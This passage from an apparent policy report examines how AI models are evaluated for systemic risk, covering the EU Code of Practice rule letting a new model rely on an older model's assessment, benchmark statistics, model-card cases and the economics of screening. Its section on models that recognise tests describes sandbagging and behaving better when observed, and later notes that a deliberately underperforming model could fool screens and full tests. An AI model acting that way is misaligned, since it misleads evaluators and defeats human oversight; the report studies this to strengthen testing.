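At that rate, the best models can handle tasks about three times as long after six months (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2), so a capability class can be out of date before a regulator finishes its report. Measuring the horizon also becomes more expensive as it grows, because testers need tasks that take a skilled person several days and must measure how long those tasks take. METR also notes that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, where even a careful tester may not be able to tell how well a model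 has done.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. A nanoparticle may change when it enters the lung, but it doesn't respond to being observed. A model's training data includes descriptions of safety tests, and a test often differs from real use in recognisable ways. For example, the files may be unusually tidy, or the chance to do something wrong may be too convenient. A model that recognises a test could refuse something it would otherwise do, or deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This could happen without a secret plan, because training may have taught the model to behave better when it is given this kind of question.

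In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 0.83 on the same kind of ranking measure as in the table above, where 0.5 is guessing. People scored 0.92. The models that companies release today are considerably more capable than the ones tested.

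A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that ability. Evaluators can look for written remarks in which a model suspects a test, but a model may notice one without writing anything down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe" and that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company thinks.

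When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the effect depends on the kind of safety test. In a capability test, the main worry is that the model does worse than it could. Testers can partly deal with this by fine-tuning the model to do its best on similar tasks, and a high score is still convincing because a model can't fake the solution to a hard problem. In a propensity test, the worry is that the model behaves better than it normally would, so reassuring results are the hardest to trust. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but they also have to monitor the model in ordinary use to learn how it behaves when it isn't being tested.

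## Letting one AI model rely on another's safety assessment

Thorough tests of an AI model can take weeks, and some companies now release new versions almost that often. Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice lets a developer skip some of the work if a new model seems no more dangerous than an older one. This rule is the closest thing in AI regulation to read-across. The source is the older model, which the Code calls a *safe reference model*, and the target is the new one, a *similarly safe or safer model*.

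A developer applies the rule to one systemic risk at a time. Developers must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. A developer might rely on an older model's assessment for manipulation but still need to assess the new model fully for cyberattacks.

### Choosing a safe reference model

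A reference model must normally have completed the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, must also have received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code came out on July 10, 2025, can serve as a reference without meeting either condition.

The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think that model's risk is unacceptable. Under the Code, a developer is assumed to know enough about its own models, and about another company's model if it has everything needed to assess that model fully, including the weights. Companies rarely share this much with competitors, so most reference models will probably come from the same developer as the new one.

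The Code doesn't say whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can later serve as a reference. Such a model probably can't if it skipped parts of the full assessment. Otherwise a developer could release ten models in a row, each scoring one point higher than the last, and the tenth would score 10 points above the only fully assessed model.

### Showing that the new model is no more dangerous

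The new model has to meet three conditions. One is that the developer works through the ways the harm could happen and foresees none that differ materially from those for the reference model. For example, a model that can operate a computer could take part in a cyberattack in ways that a text-only model could not, even if both know the same amount about hacking.

The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant, up-to-date, "light-weight" benchmarks. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk. These benchmarks can be quick to run, but the developer must still make a proper effort to draw out what the model can do.

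Finally, the developer must not know of any difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. This condition covers tendencies and safeguards as well as abilities, which is important because a small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves without raising its scores.

A developer must leave a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The Code gives no number for this margin or for the negligible one.

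If the new model qualifies, the developer is excused from several duties:

| Duty | What changes for a similarly safe or safer model |
| --- | --- |
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | Not required for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access to the model after release | Not required for the risk in question |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable | Not required if the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified |
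| Publish a summary of the model's safety report, where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The developer must still monitor the model, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report explaining why both models meet their conditions. The Code is less clear about how much internal testing the developer can skip. It refers to "reduced" parts of the assessment but doesn't list which tests a developer may shorten.

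### How much a benchmark comparison can show

Suppose a reference model answers 62% of 200 questions correctly, and a new model answers 60% of 200 correctly. The new model looks slightly weaker, but it may have been unlucky with its questions. If the two samples are independent, the upper limit for the true difference is

−0.02 + 1.645 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ +0.06

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample of questions to another. Multiplying it by 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound, so a limit calculated this way will be too low about 5% of the time. The new model could therefore be up to 6 points better than the reference, despite its lower score. With 2,000 questions for each model, the limit falls to about 0.5 points.

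A developer can narrow the range further by giving both models the same questions, so that neither gets an easier set. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, then reveal no difference between them. If *d* is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right and *n* is the number of questions, the limit becomes

−0.02 + 1.645 × √((d − 0.02²) / n)

Suppose the models differ on 20 of 200 questions, with the reference alone right on 12 and the new model alone right on 8. The scores can still be 62% and 60%, but the limit is now 1.7 points instead of 6:

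| Questions | Models differ on | Upper limit for the new model's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 for each model, separate samples | – | 6.0 points |
| 2,000 for each model, separate samples | – | 0.5 points |
| The same 200 for both | 30% of questions | 4.4 points |
| The same 200 for both | 10% of questions | 1.7 points |
| The same 2,000 for both | 10% of questions | −0.8 points |

In the last row, even the upper limit is below zero, so the developer can be fairly confident that the new model is weaker on this benchmark. Pairing helps most when the models succeed and fail on the same questions. Versions of one model probably often do, since Kim and colleagues found that related models tend to share mistakes.

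Developers should not treat the lack of a statistically significant increase as proof of no increase. If the new model were truly 5 points better, a comparison using 200 separate questions for each model would fail to show a significant increase about 73% of the time. Using fewer questions would make it even easier for the new model to qualify.

Drug researchers handle this problem with non-inferiority trials, in which they decide beforehand how large a difference to tolerate. An AI developer could similarly set a limit of 2 points and require the upper bound on the difference to be below it. With 200 questions, the new model would then pass only the paired test in which the models differ on 10% of questions.

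Some tolerance is necessary, because the new model must meet the condition on every relevant benchmark. Suppose two models are equally capable and a developer compares them on five benchmarks. If the results are independent and ties are rare, the chance that the new model scores no higher than the other on any of the five is only about 3% (0.5⁵).

Sample sizes can be small in practice. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public index that sorts safety benchmarks by the Code's four risks and uses 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks, or about 63 per benchmark. With 63 separate questions for each model, the upper limit in the example would be about 12 points. The index wasn't designed for Appendix 2 comparisons, but a company that used samples this small for them would learn little about whether its new model was more capable.

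These limits account only for chance in which questions the test includes, not for a benchmark that measures the wrong skill or a tester who fails to draw out the new model's abilities. Companies usually want high scores to advertise, but under this rule a low score saves them work. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests could also be wrongly allowed to rely on another model's assessment.

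### How the rule compares with the one for nanoforms

The AI rule is closer to read-across between nanoforms than to a set of similar nanoforms, for which one justification must cover every endpoint. An AI developer can rely on an older model's assessment for one risk and run a full assessment for another, just as a company can use read-across for the gut but not the liver.

An AI developer can use the rule only to argue that a model is safe, whereas read-across can also predict harm. As with nanomaterials, a prediction of safety needs stronger proof than a prediction of harm. The Code's safety margin helps to provide that proof, but the developer decides how wide the margin should be.

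Outsiders also have less chance to check the evidence. Di Cristo and colleagues relied partly on published animal studies of silica, which anyone can look up and dispute. An AI developer usually owns both models, runs the tests and decides whether the results are close enough. The AI Office sees the justification, but the developer needn't publish even a summary of it, so the public may never learn that the developer relied on another model's assessment.

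Accepting models from before July 2025 as reference models is the largest departure from toxicology. The EU's cosmetics committee could not use read-across for silica because it had no well-tested source material. An AI model from before the Code can be the source even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. For models already on the market by then, the rules become enforceable a year later than for newer ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The Commission therefore can't enforce the rules for such a reference model until August 2027.

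The exception has a practical justification, since many people had already used these models and fully assessing each one would have taken evaluators away from newer and more capable models. But a period without a disaster is weak evidence about rare disasters. If one happened every five years on average, there would still be an 82% chance of none in a given year. The exception should matter less over time for the most capable models, because hardly any of them will score as low as a model from early 2025. It may remain useful for small, cheap models.

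### When a model needs a new assessment

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if a serious incident shows that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it had skipped for the newer model.

Six months is a long time to leave a model on the market after the main argument for its safety has failed, but the developer may have to act sooner. The Code treats a reference model and the models compared with it as similar models, and it lists a serious incident involving a similar model as grounds for updating a safety report. Other grounds include a material change in how people use the model, or a new testing method that casts doubt on the old results. If the developer concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, it must reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.

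METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, suggests checking whether a model has changed with every doubling of effective compute and every round of training after the first large run. A developer would also check before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or letting it run important internal operations. The developer would do a full assessment only if one of these quick checks showed a material change.

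METR interprets Appendix 2 as allowing less outside evaluation, simpler reports, and lighter tests that confirm the new model is still within established bounds. The developer would still watch for unexpected behaviour and fully assess any risk for which the models are not similar. METR wrote the template for a hypothetical company and says it doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal policy.

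Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google normally runs a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model. A later version of that model needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, staff consider the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and general benchmark scores. They may also run short versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

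Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This gives the company a safety margin for both future progress and measurement error.

Anthropic's trigger is less specific. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic must discuss how a new model affects its previous risk report if the model is "significantly more capable".

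### How companies use earlier assessments

Google's model cards contain the clearest public examples of a developer relying on one model's safety assessment to release another, although they cite the company's own framework and not Appendix 2. The simplest case is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). The company had tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached no critical capability level. Gemini 3 Flash was less capable, so the company relied on the Pro results when it released Flash.

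Later cases were harder. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, as did Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). All three cards state that the new model "excels at agents and coding" but has no material increase in performance in the areas that the safety framework covers. The published scores for the two July models look quite different:

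| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro (the reference) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 54.2% | 54.2% | 58.7% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 73.8% | 54.0% | 78.0% |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 42.6% | 39.2% | 63.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.0% |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (office work, rating) | 965 | 1140 | 1421 |

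Flash-Lite scored no higher than the reference on four of these five benchmarks, so the comparison is fairly convincing. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored higher on all five, with a 21-point lead in machine learning engineering. METR's template lists MLE-Bench among its example tests for loss of control, because a model that is good at this work could speed up AI research. If MLE-Bench counts as relevant, Gemini 3.6 Flash would probably fail the Code's second condition for loss of control.

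Google may have had unpublished results that justified its conclusion. Its framework also measures a model against critical levels, whereas Appendix 2 of the Code compares it with the reference model. A model can improve a great deal on the reference and still be well below a critical level.

Google relied on the older model for some risks but ran additional cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It found both models below the critical level. This is a sensible use of grouping, because the extra testing went to the risk where the older model had come closest to the limit.

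In August, Google assessed the next version in full. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached no critical level and was below the alert threshold for AI research, though it was better at coding than 3.6 Flash. Google was therefore probably right about 3.6 Flash and AI research.

The full assessment also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which the earlier cards had not mentioned. Some experts could get accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both test scenarios. Google judged it below the critical level because average results were modest and some details required an expert to steer the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released only weeks earlier, may have been near or past the same alert threshold, and readers can't tell which from its published coding and office-work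 scores. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also better than 3.1 Pro at understanding its situation and could recognise a testing environment, which makes later test results harder to trust.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) then relied on the results for 3.7 Flash. In each case, Google compared the new model with one it had fully assessed, which prevents small increases from accumulating unnoticed. But the card for 3.8 Flash mentions no extra tests for cyberattacks or weapons, although 3.7 Flash had reached alert thresholds in both areas. On an automated test of content safety in several languages, 3.8 Flash also did 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor. Google's reviewers found that the flagged answers were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, and the test does not measure catastrophic harm. Still, a model's safeguards can weaken even if its capabilities stay about the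 same.

Anthropic has published new test results even for models it considered less capable than its best. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes, based on new evaluations covering weapons, automated research and misalignment, that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A month later, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5. It rated Sonnet 5's risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so reusing an earlier Sonnet's result would have understated the risk.

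A company can also use reference models to choose safeguards. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, and treated it as able to help with known weapons. If Sonnet 5.5 turns out to be less capable than that, the main drawback is some unnecessary filtering.

### Objections to the rule

People objected to this kind of reasoning before the Code existed. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google planned to publish its fuller safety reports "once per model family". An AI governance expert warned that Google might not publish separate results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

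Appendix 2 is stricter than either practice because a developer must compare specific versions and justify the result to the AI Office. But its condition about differences between the models covers only known or reasonably foreseeable ones. A developer that looks less carefully will know of fewer differences, and the rule also removes the outside evaluators who might have found the others. Requiring a short test of the new model's behaviour for each risk, in addition to the capability benchmarks, would reduce this problem.

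Another difficulty is that companies judge their own models. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, finds that company safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Without a threshold set in advance, a company can decide what counts as a "material" increase after seeing the scores. The AI Office can ask for many random samples of a model's test answers, which would help it catch careless work, but its small staff can't examine every comparison closely.

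Defenders of the rule can point to the pace of releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to July 21, August 13 and September 2, which are 17 and 14 business days apart. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests of systemic risk. Evaluators could test several models at once, but would spend much of their time repeating tests on similar ones. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* connects the Code's approach to the EU's legal principle of proportionality, because lighter tests determine whether a developer has to run more extensive ones.

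The number of models may also grow beyond what the Code's drafters planned for. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's compute threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest. They also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

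Appendix 2 could reduce the work for many of those models, but mainly for established companies. A company releasing its first large model has no earlier model of its own to use as a reference and is unlikely to know enough about a competitor's. It would have to complete the full assessment even if its model were weaker than dozens already on the market.

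## When grouping is worth its errors

Grouping requires fewer tests but lets some hazardous products through. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what a test costs, how often the grouping is wrong and how much damage a missed hazard does. Combining these in one calculation, even with invented numbers, shows which matter most.

### The break-even point

Suppose a regulator oversees N AI models, of which a share p are hazardous. A full test costs c per model. The regulator could first run a *screen*, such as a short benchmark, on every model at a cost of k each, and fully test only the models it flags. The screen's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of hazardous models that it flags, and its *specificity*, f, is the share of harmless models that it clears. L is the average loss from an undetected hazardous model. If one such model in a hundred causes $1 billion of damage and the rest cause none,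 L is $10 million.

If the full test is perfect, screening first is cheaper than testing everything when

c[1 − ps − (1 − p)(1 − f)] > k + p(1 − s)L

The left-hand side is the saving per model on full tests. The right-hand side is the cost of the screen plus the expected loss from hazardous models that it clears. N cancels out, so the answer is the same for 200 models as for 2,000.

If a regulator has 200 models to assess and 5% are hazardous, a screen that catches 90% of hazardous models and clears 80% of harmless ones will, on average, flag 9 of the 10 hazardous models and 38 of the 190 harmless ones. Those 47 models then go to full testing. If screening a model costs 2% as much as a full test, screening all 200 costs as much as 4 full tests. Compared with fully testing every model, the regulator saves the cost of 149 full tests and misses one hazardous model on average, so screening is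 worthwhile if a miss costs less than about 149 full tests.

Changing one or two of the assumptions can move this figure a long way:

| Change to the example | Full tests needed | Hazardous models missed | Break-even loss per miss, in full tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47 | 1 | 149 |
| Only 1% of models are hazardous | 41 | 0.2 | 773 |
| 20% of models are hazardous | 68 | 4 | 32 |
| The screen costs 30% as much as a full test | 47 | 1 | 93 |
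| The screen catches 95% of hazards but flags 76% of harmless models | 154 | 0.5 | 84 |

Screening is most attractive when hazards are rare, because there are few to miss. The last row uses the error rates calculated earlier for predicting a model's success on unfamiliar benchmarks. That screen misses half as many hazards as the original screen, but it sends so many harmless models to full testing that it saves little.

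The calculation assumes that the regulator could afford 200 full tests. Suppose it can afford only 51, the combined cost of screening and the 47 follow-up tests. If it tested 51 models at random, it would find two or three of the hazardous ones on average, compared with nine if it used the screen. A regulator with a small fixed budget should therefore screen even if a miss would be very expensive. The break-even figure is more useful for deciding whether the budget is large enough.

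### When the full test also misses hazards

Now suppose the full test catches only 80% of hazards. Testing all 200 models would miss two of the ten hazardous ones. With screening, nine hazardous models reach the full test, which catches 7.2 of them, so the regulator misses 2.8 of the ten. Screening therefore adds 0.8 misses instead of one but still saves 149 full tests, and the break-even loss rises to about 186 full tests (149 / 0.8).

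A regulator loses less by skipping a full test if that test might have missed the problem anyway. If the full test caught nothing, screening would be worthwhile at any L, but only because the regulator would lose nothing by skipping the full test. A high break-even figure can therefore be a sign that the full test is bad.

In this example, the regulator would gain more by improving the full test than by running it on more models. If the test caught 90% of hazards instead of 80%, the regulator would find 0.9 more hazardous models with screening still in place. Running the weaker test on all 200 models would find only 0.8 more and require 149 extra full tests.

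The figure of 186 assumes that the full test catches hazards the screen missed as reliably as it catches other hazards. That may be wrong, because a model that deliberately underperforms could fool both tests. Full testing would then add less protection than calculated.

For some endpoints, such as loss of control, nobody knows how good the full test is, so even a figure of 80% would be a guess. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken or escape human control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them.

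### Very large losses and shared failures

Suppose a full test costs $100,000 and a missed model causes $1 billion of damage on average, 10,000 times as much. The screen in the example would then have to catch more than 99.85% of hazardous models to be worthwhile. To show with 95% confidence that it does, its developers would have to try it on about 2,000 models known to be hazardous, and it would have to catch them all. Nobody has 2,000 such models, so a screen's track record alone can't show that it is reliable enough.

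The average loss from a missed model, L, is also very uncertain when the loss would come from a rare disaster. If a missed model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, L is $1 billion and the regulator should fully test every model. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, L is $10 million, the cost of 100 full tests, and the regulator should screen. No current evaluation can distinguish these two probabilities. A regulator could instead treat the worst endpoints separately and fully test every model that might plausibly contribute to them. It could also reduce L, for example by limiting access to a model until the tests are finished.

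Correlated errors are a further problem. If the screen's errors are independent, it has about a 7% chance of missing three or more of the ten hazardous models. But if all ten descend from one base model and share the trait that can make the screen miss them, there might be a 90% chance that it catches all ten and a 10% chance that it misses all ten. The average is still one miss, and if the loss from ten failures is ten times the loss from one, the break-even loss is still 149 full tests.

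Ten failures at once may do much more than ten times the harm of one, because they could overwhelm the people who have to respond. If they do 100 times the harm instead of ten, the expected loss is ten times higher and the break-even falls to about 15 full tests. Grouping by ancestry is particularly vulnerable to simultaneous failures, because one mistaken judgement about a base model can affect every descendant. A sensible precaution is to fully test at least one member of each large family, even if the screen clears them all.

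### What AI evaluations cost

Running a benchmark on one model can cost anything from pocket change to thousands of dollars. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, cost $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in April 2025 but only $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests AI agents on earth science and natural hazards, found a similar range among newer models. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites costs for software engineering benchmarks, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects figures for larger evaluations:

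| Evaluation | Cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EarthVerse on DeepSeek V4 Flash | $44 | *EarthVerse* |
| EarthVerse on Claude Fable 5 | $3,272 | *EarthVerse* |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, once, on the most expensive of three models | Over $2,200 | *EarlyEval* |
| MLE-Bench, one attempt at each of 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench, reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
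| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 9 models on 9 benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 | Hugging Face |
| The same leaderboard with eight runs each | About $320,000 | Hugging Face |

One run is often not enough, because agents are inconsistent. Hugging Face cites a benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Safety testers need repeated runs to tell whether a dangerous ability works occasionally or every time.

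With eight runs each, the leaderboard costs about $36,000 per model. If that were the full test, the break-even loss in the original example would be about $5.3 million. But these prices mostly cover computing, and people also have to design the tasks, read the results and sometimes take part, as in the 512-hour exercise with Mythos 5.2 described earlier. If staff time brought the cost to $1 million per model, the break-even loss would be $149 million. A $1 million test would still cost less than the roughly $4.5 million per nanomaterial implied by the 2009 estimate of thorough testing.

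Computing time is easier to buy than expert time. Each attempt at an MLE-Bench competition takes 24 hours, but a company with enough chips can run all 75 at once. Extra chips would not have helped METR much to interpret the results of its ten-day evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

A screen costing 2% of a full test is realistic for some benchmarks but not for others. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the computing needed for a large collection of exam-style tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction was only a factor of 2 to 3.5. A screen that costs half as much as the full test lowers the break-even loss from 149 full tests to 53. The method for agent benchmarks also keeps only tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, so it would drop the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability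 might first appear.

Another way to save money is to run the model at a lower effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings. The model scored 58 on the company's index at the lowest setting and 66 at the highest, which used 11 times as many output tokens. A low-effort run could serve as a cheap screen if the cut-off allows for the lower score.

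There are also more things to test than there are models. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares 432 configurations of AI agents, varying the model, its reasoning and the information it receives, with five runs of each. The average run cost between $0.11 and $0.42, depending on the task, so all 2,160 runs would cost roughly $230 to $920. That is affordable for tasks lasting a few minutes, but if each run cost as much as a PaperBench evaluation, the same comparison would cost about $20 million.

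Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, so a result that costs $1,000 today might cost between about $1 and $111 a year later. Waiting would make the test much cheaper, but by then many more people could afford to use the ability for harm. Cottier thinks thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year. This is a reason to spend most on testing the first models to reach a new level and to use their results to plan cheaper tests of later ones.

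### How to validate a class

All of these calculations depend on s and f, which someone has to measure. OECD's *Guidance on Grouping of Chemicals, Second Edition* (2014) tells assessors to first state why the members of a class should behave alike, then gather and check the data on each member. They then make a table of every member and endpoint, showing where data exist. A consistent pattern across the table makes each result more credible. If a new result conflicts with the pattern, assessors should re-evaluate the class and may have to rebuild it.

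An assessor can check the pattern by hiding each known result in turn and predicting it from the others. Suppose six AI models in one class score 31, 34, 36, 38, 41 and 60 on an expensive hacking test, and the assessor predicts each score from the average of the other five. The predictions for the first five models are off by between 1 and 11 points. The prediction for the sixth is 36, which is 24 points too low. If 50 were the threshold for extra safeguards, an assessor relying on read-across would have wrongly cleared this model.

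The average error in this example is only 8.4 points, so the assessor should also report the spread within the class and the worst underestimate. Removing the last model would make the class look much better, but this is legitimate only if the assessor can give a reason that was identifiable before the expensive test, such as distillation from a stronger model. Without such a reason, nobody will be able to recognise the next exception in advance.

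Closely related models can make a class look more predictable than it is. If two of the six models are nearly identical, hiding one still leaves the other in the data. Assessors should therefore also hide a whole family at a time. If they want to apply the rule to future models, they should fit it to older models and check it on newer ones, as Ruan and colleagues did with their benchmark scores.

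Every rule also needs a stated range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined METR's time-horizon measure using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need for it. Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes but rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who validated a class only on short tasks would badly misjudge what its members could do on long ones.

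Measurements can be wrong in the same direction for every model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined errors in the human times used to calculate time horizons. A systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would shift a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 20 hours could be 9 or 46. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons therefore seem safer for comparing models than for deciding whether one has crossed a fixed limit.

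A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that many harmlessness tests mostly reflected general capability. A class based on such a test could pass every statistical check and still be weak evidence of which models are harmless.

### Testing models that look safe

To estimate how many hazards a screen misses, a regulator has to fully test some cleared models as well as the flagged ones. It should choose the cleared models at random, because developers may learn to keep their models within a known cut-off, as they may already do with compute thresholds, but they can't predict a random draw.

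A few random tests reveal little when hazards are rare. In the original example, the screen clears 153 models, one of them hazardous. If the regulator tests 15 at random, it has only about a 10% chance of finding that one. Even if all 15 are harmless, up to 18% of the cleared models could still be hazardous, as far as the regulator can tell from those tests. It needs about 150 clean results to lower that limit to 2%, and would probably have to collect them over several years.

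The shortage of known hazards is even more serious. If developers try a screen on ten hazardous models and it catches nine, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 99.7%. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the break-even loss could range from 34 full tests to more than 5,800. Regulators could get more data by fine-tuning models in secure laboratories to have dangerous abilities, but a screen that catches these abilities may miss those that arise naturally.

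Measuring rare failures requires more tasks as well as more models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that finding the length of task a model completes 99% of the time, instead of 50%, would require many more tasks. Those tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to time people on them reliably.

Models change while evaluators collect data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, which would be about a tenfold increase in a year. Data collected over several years would mostly describe models that nobody uses any more. A toxicologist who spends five years validating a rule about fibres doesn't have this problem, because the fibres stay the same. AI evaluators should give each class an expiry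 date and re-estimate its error rates with every new generation of models, even if this means never having as much data as they would like.

### Combining screens with full tests

A regulator can test in tiers, starting with a cheap screen, then running targeted tests of the endpoints that cause concern, and doing a full assessment only where doubts remain. DF4nanoGrouping works roughly like this, with animal studies in its last tier.

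The savings from each extra tier of testing have to outweigh the errors it adds. Suppose the regulator gives the 47 flagged models a targeted test that costs a fifth as much as a full one, catches 95% of hazardous models and clears 75% of harmless ones. About 18 models then go to full assessment. The total cost falls from 51 full tests to about 31, but the regulator misses another 0.45 hazardous models on average. The extra tier is worth adding only if missing a hazardous model costs less than about 43 full tests.

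For a more serious harm, the regulator should use the targeted test to plan the full assessment, not to cancel it. A model that does well on hacking tasks but knows little biology might get three weeks of cybersecurity testing and two days on biological weapons. The regulator could also use *EarlyEval*'s method to save money on each task without dropping any in advance. The method predicts partway through a run whether an agent will succeed and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough.

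Products that don't fit any class should go straight to individual testing. Suppose 10 of the 200 models use unfamiliar training methods, or only work with tools that the screen can't accommodate. Fully testing all ten, rather than treating them like the rest, adds the equivalent of about seven and a half full tests. That is a small addition, and it avoids guessing about the models that assessors understand least. This rule also gives developers a reason to supply missing information, since they can avoid the full test by showing that their model belongs in a class.

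Outside reviews of AI companies already vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, because they based it solely on the company's internal report. Such a review can find weak arguments in the report but not evidence that the company overlooked. Anthropic also announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, which allows a deeper review. A regulator could use the lighter review for most models and the deeper one for those that a screen flags, plus a few chosen at random.

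### Who should bear the burden of proof

A developer pays for full testing, but the public bears most of the loss if a hazardous model gets through. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of that loss, in the original example it would prefer screening to full testing until a miss cost society as much as 1,490 full tests, ten times the true break-even point. This is a good reason not to let developers decide alone which models may skip a test, even if they are honest about the evidence.

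The developer should therefore have to show that a model belongs in a low-risk class, because it knows the most about the model and gains if the model is exempt from testing. The proof required should depend on what the class is used for. The OECD accepts that the standard of proof will differ between, for example, deciding which chemicals to examine first and classifying a hazard. Rough similarity to other models in the class may be enough to justify testing a model later, but exempting it from biological weapons testing would need much stronger evidence.

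The opposite rule, that regulators must prove a hazard before they can require tests, is circular because the tests produce the proof. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument about AI policy, and add that companies have a reason not to look for hazards. They quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help someone suing them. If the law requires every developer to keep such records, a careful company is no longer at a disadvantage for writing down its concerns.

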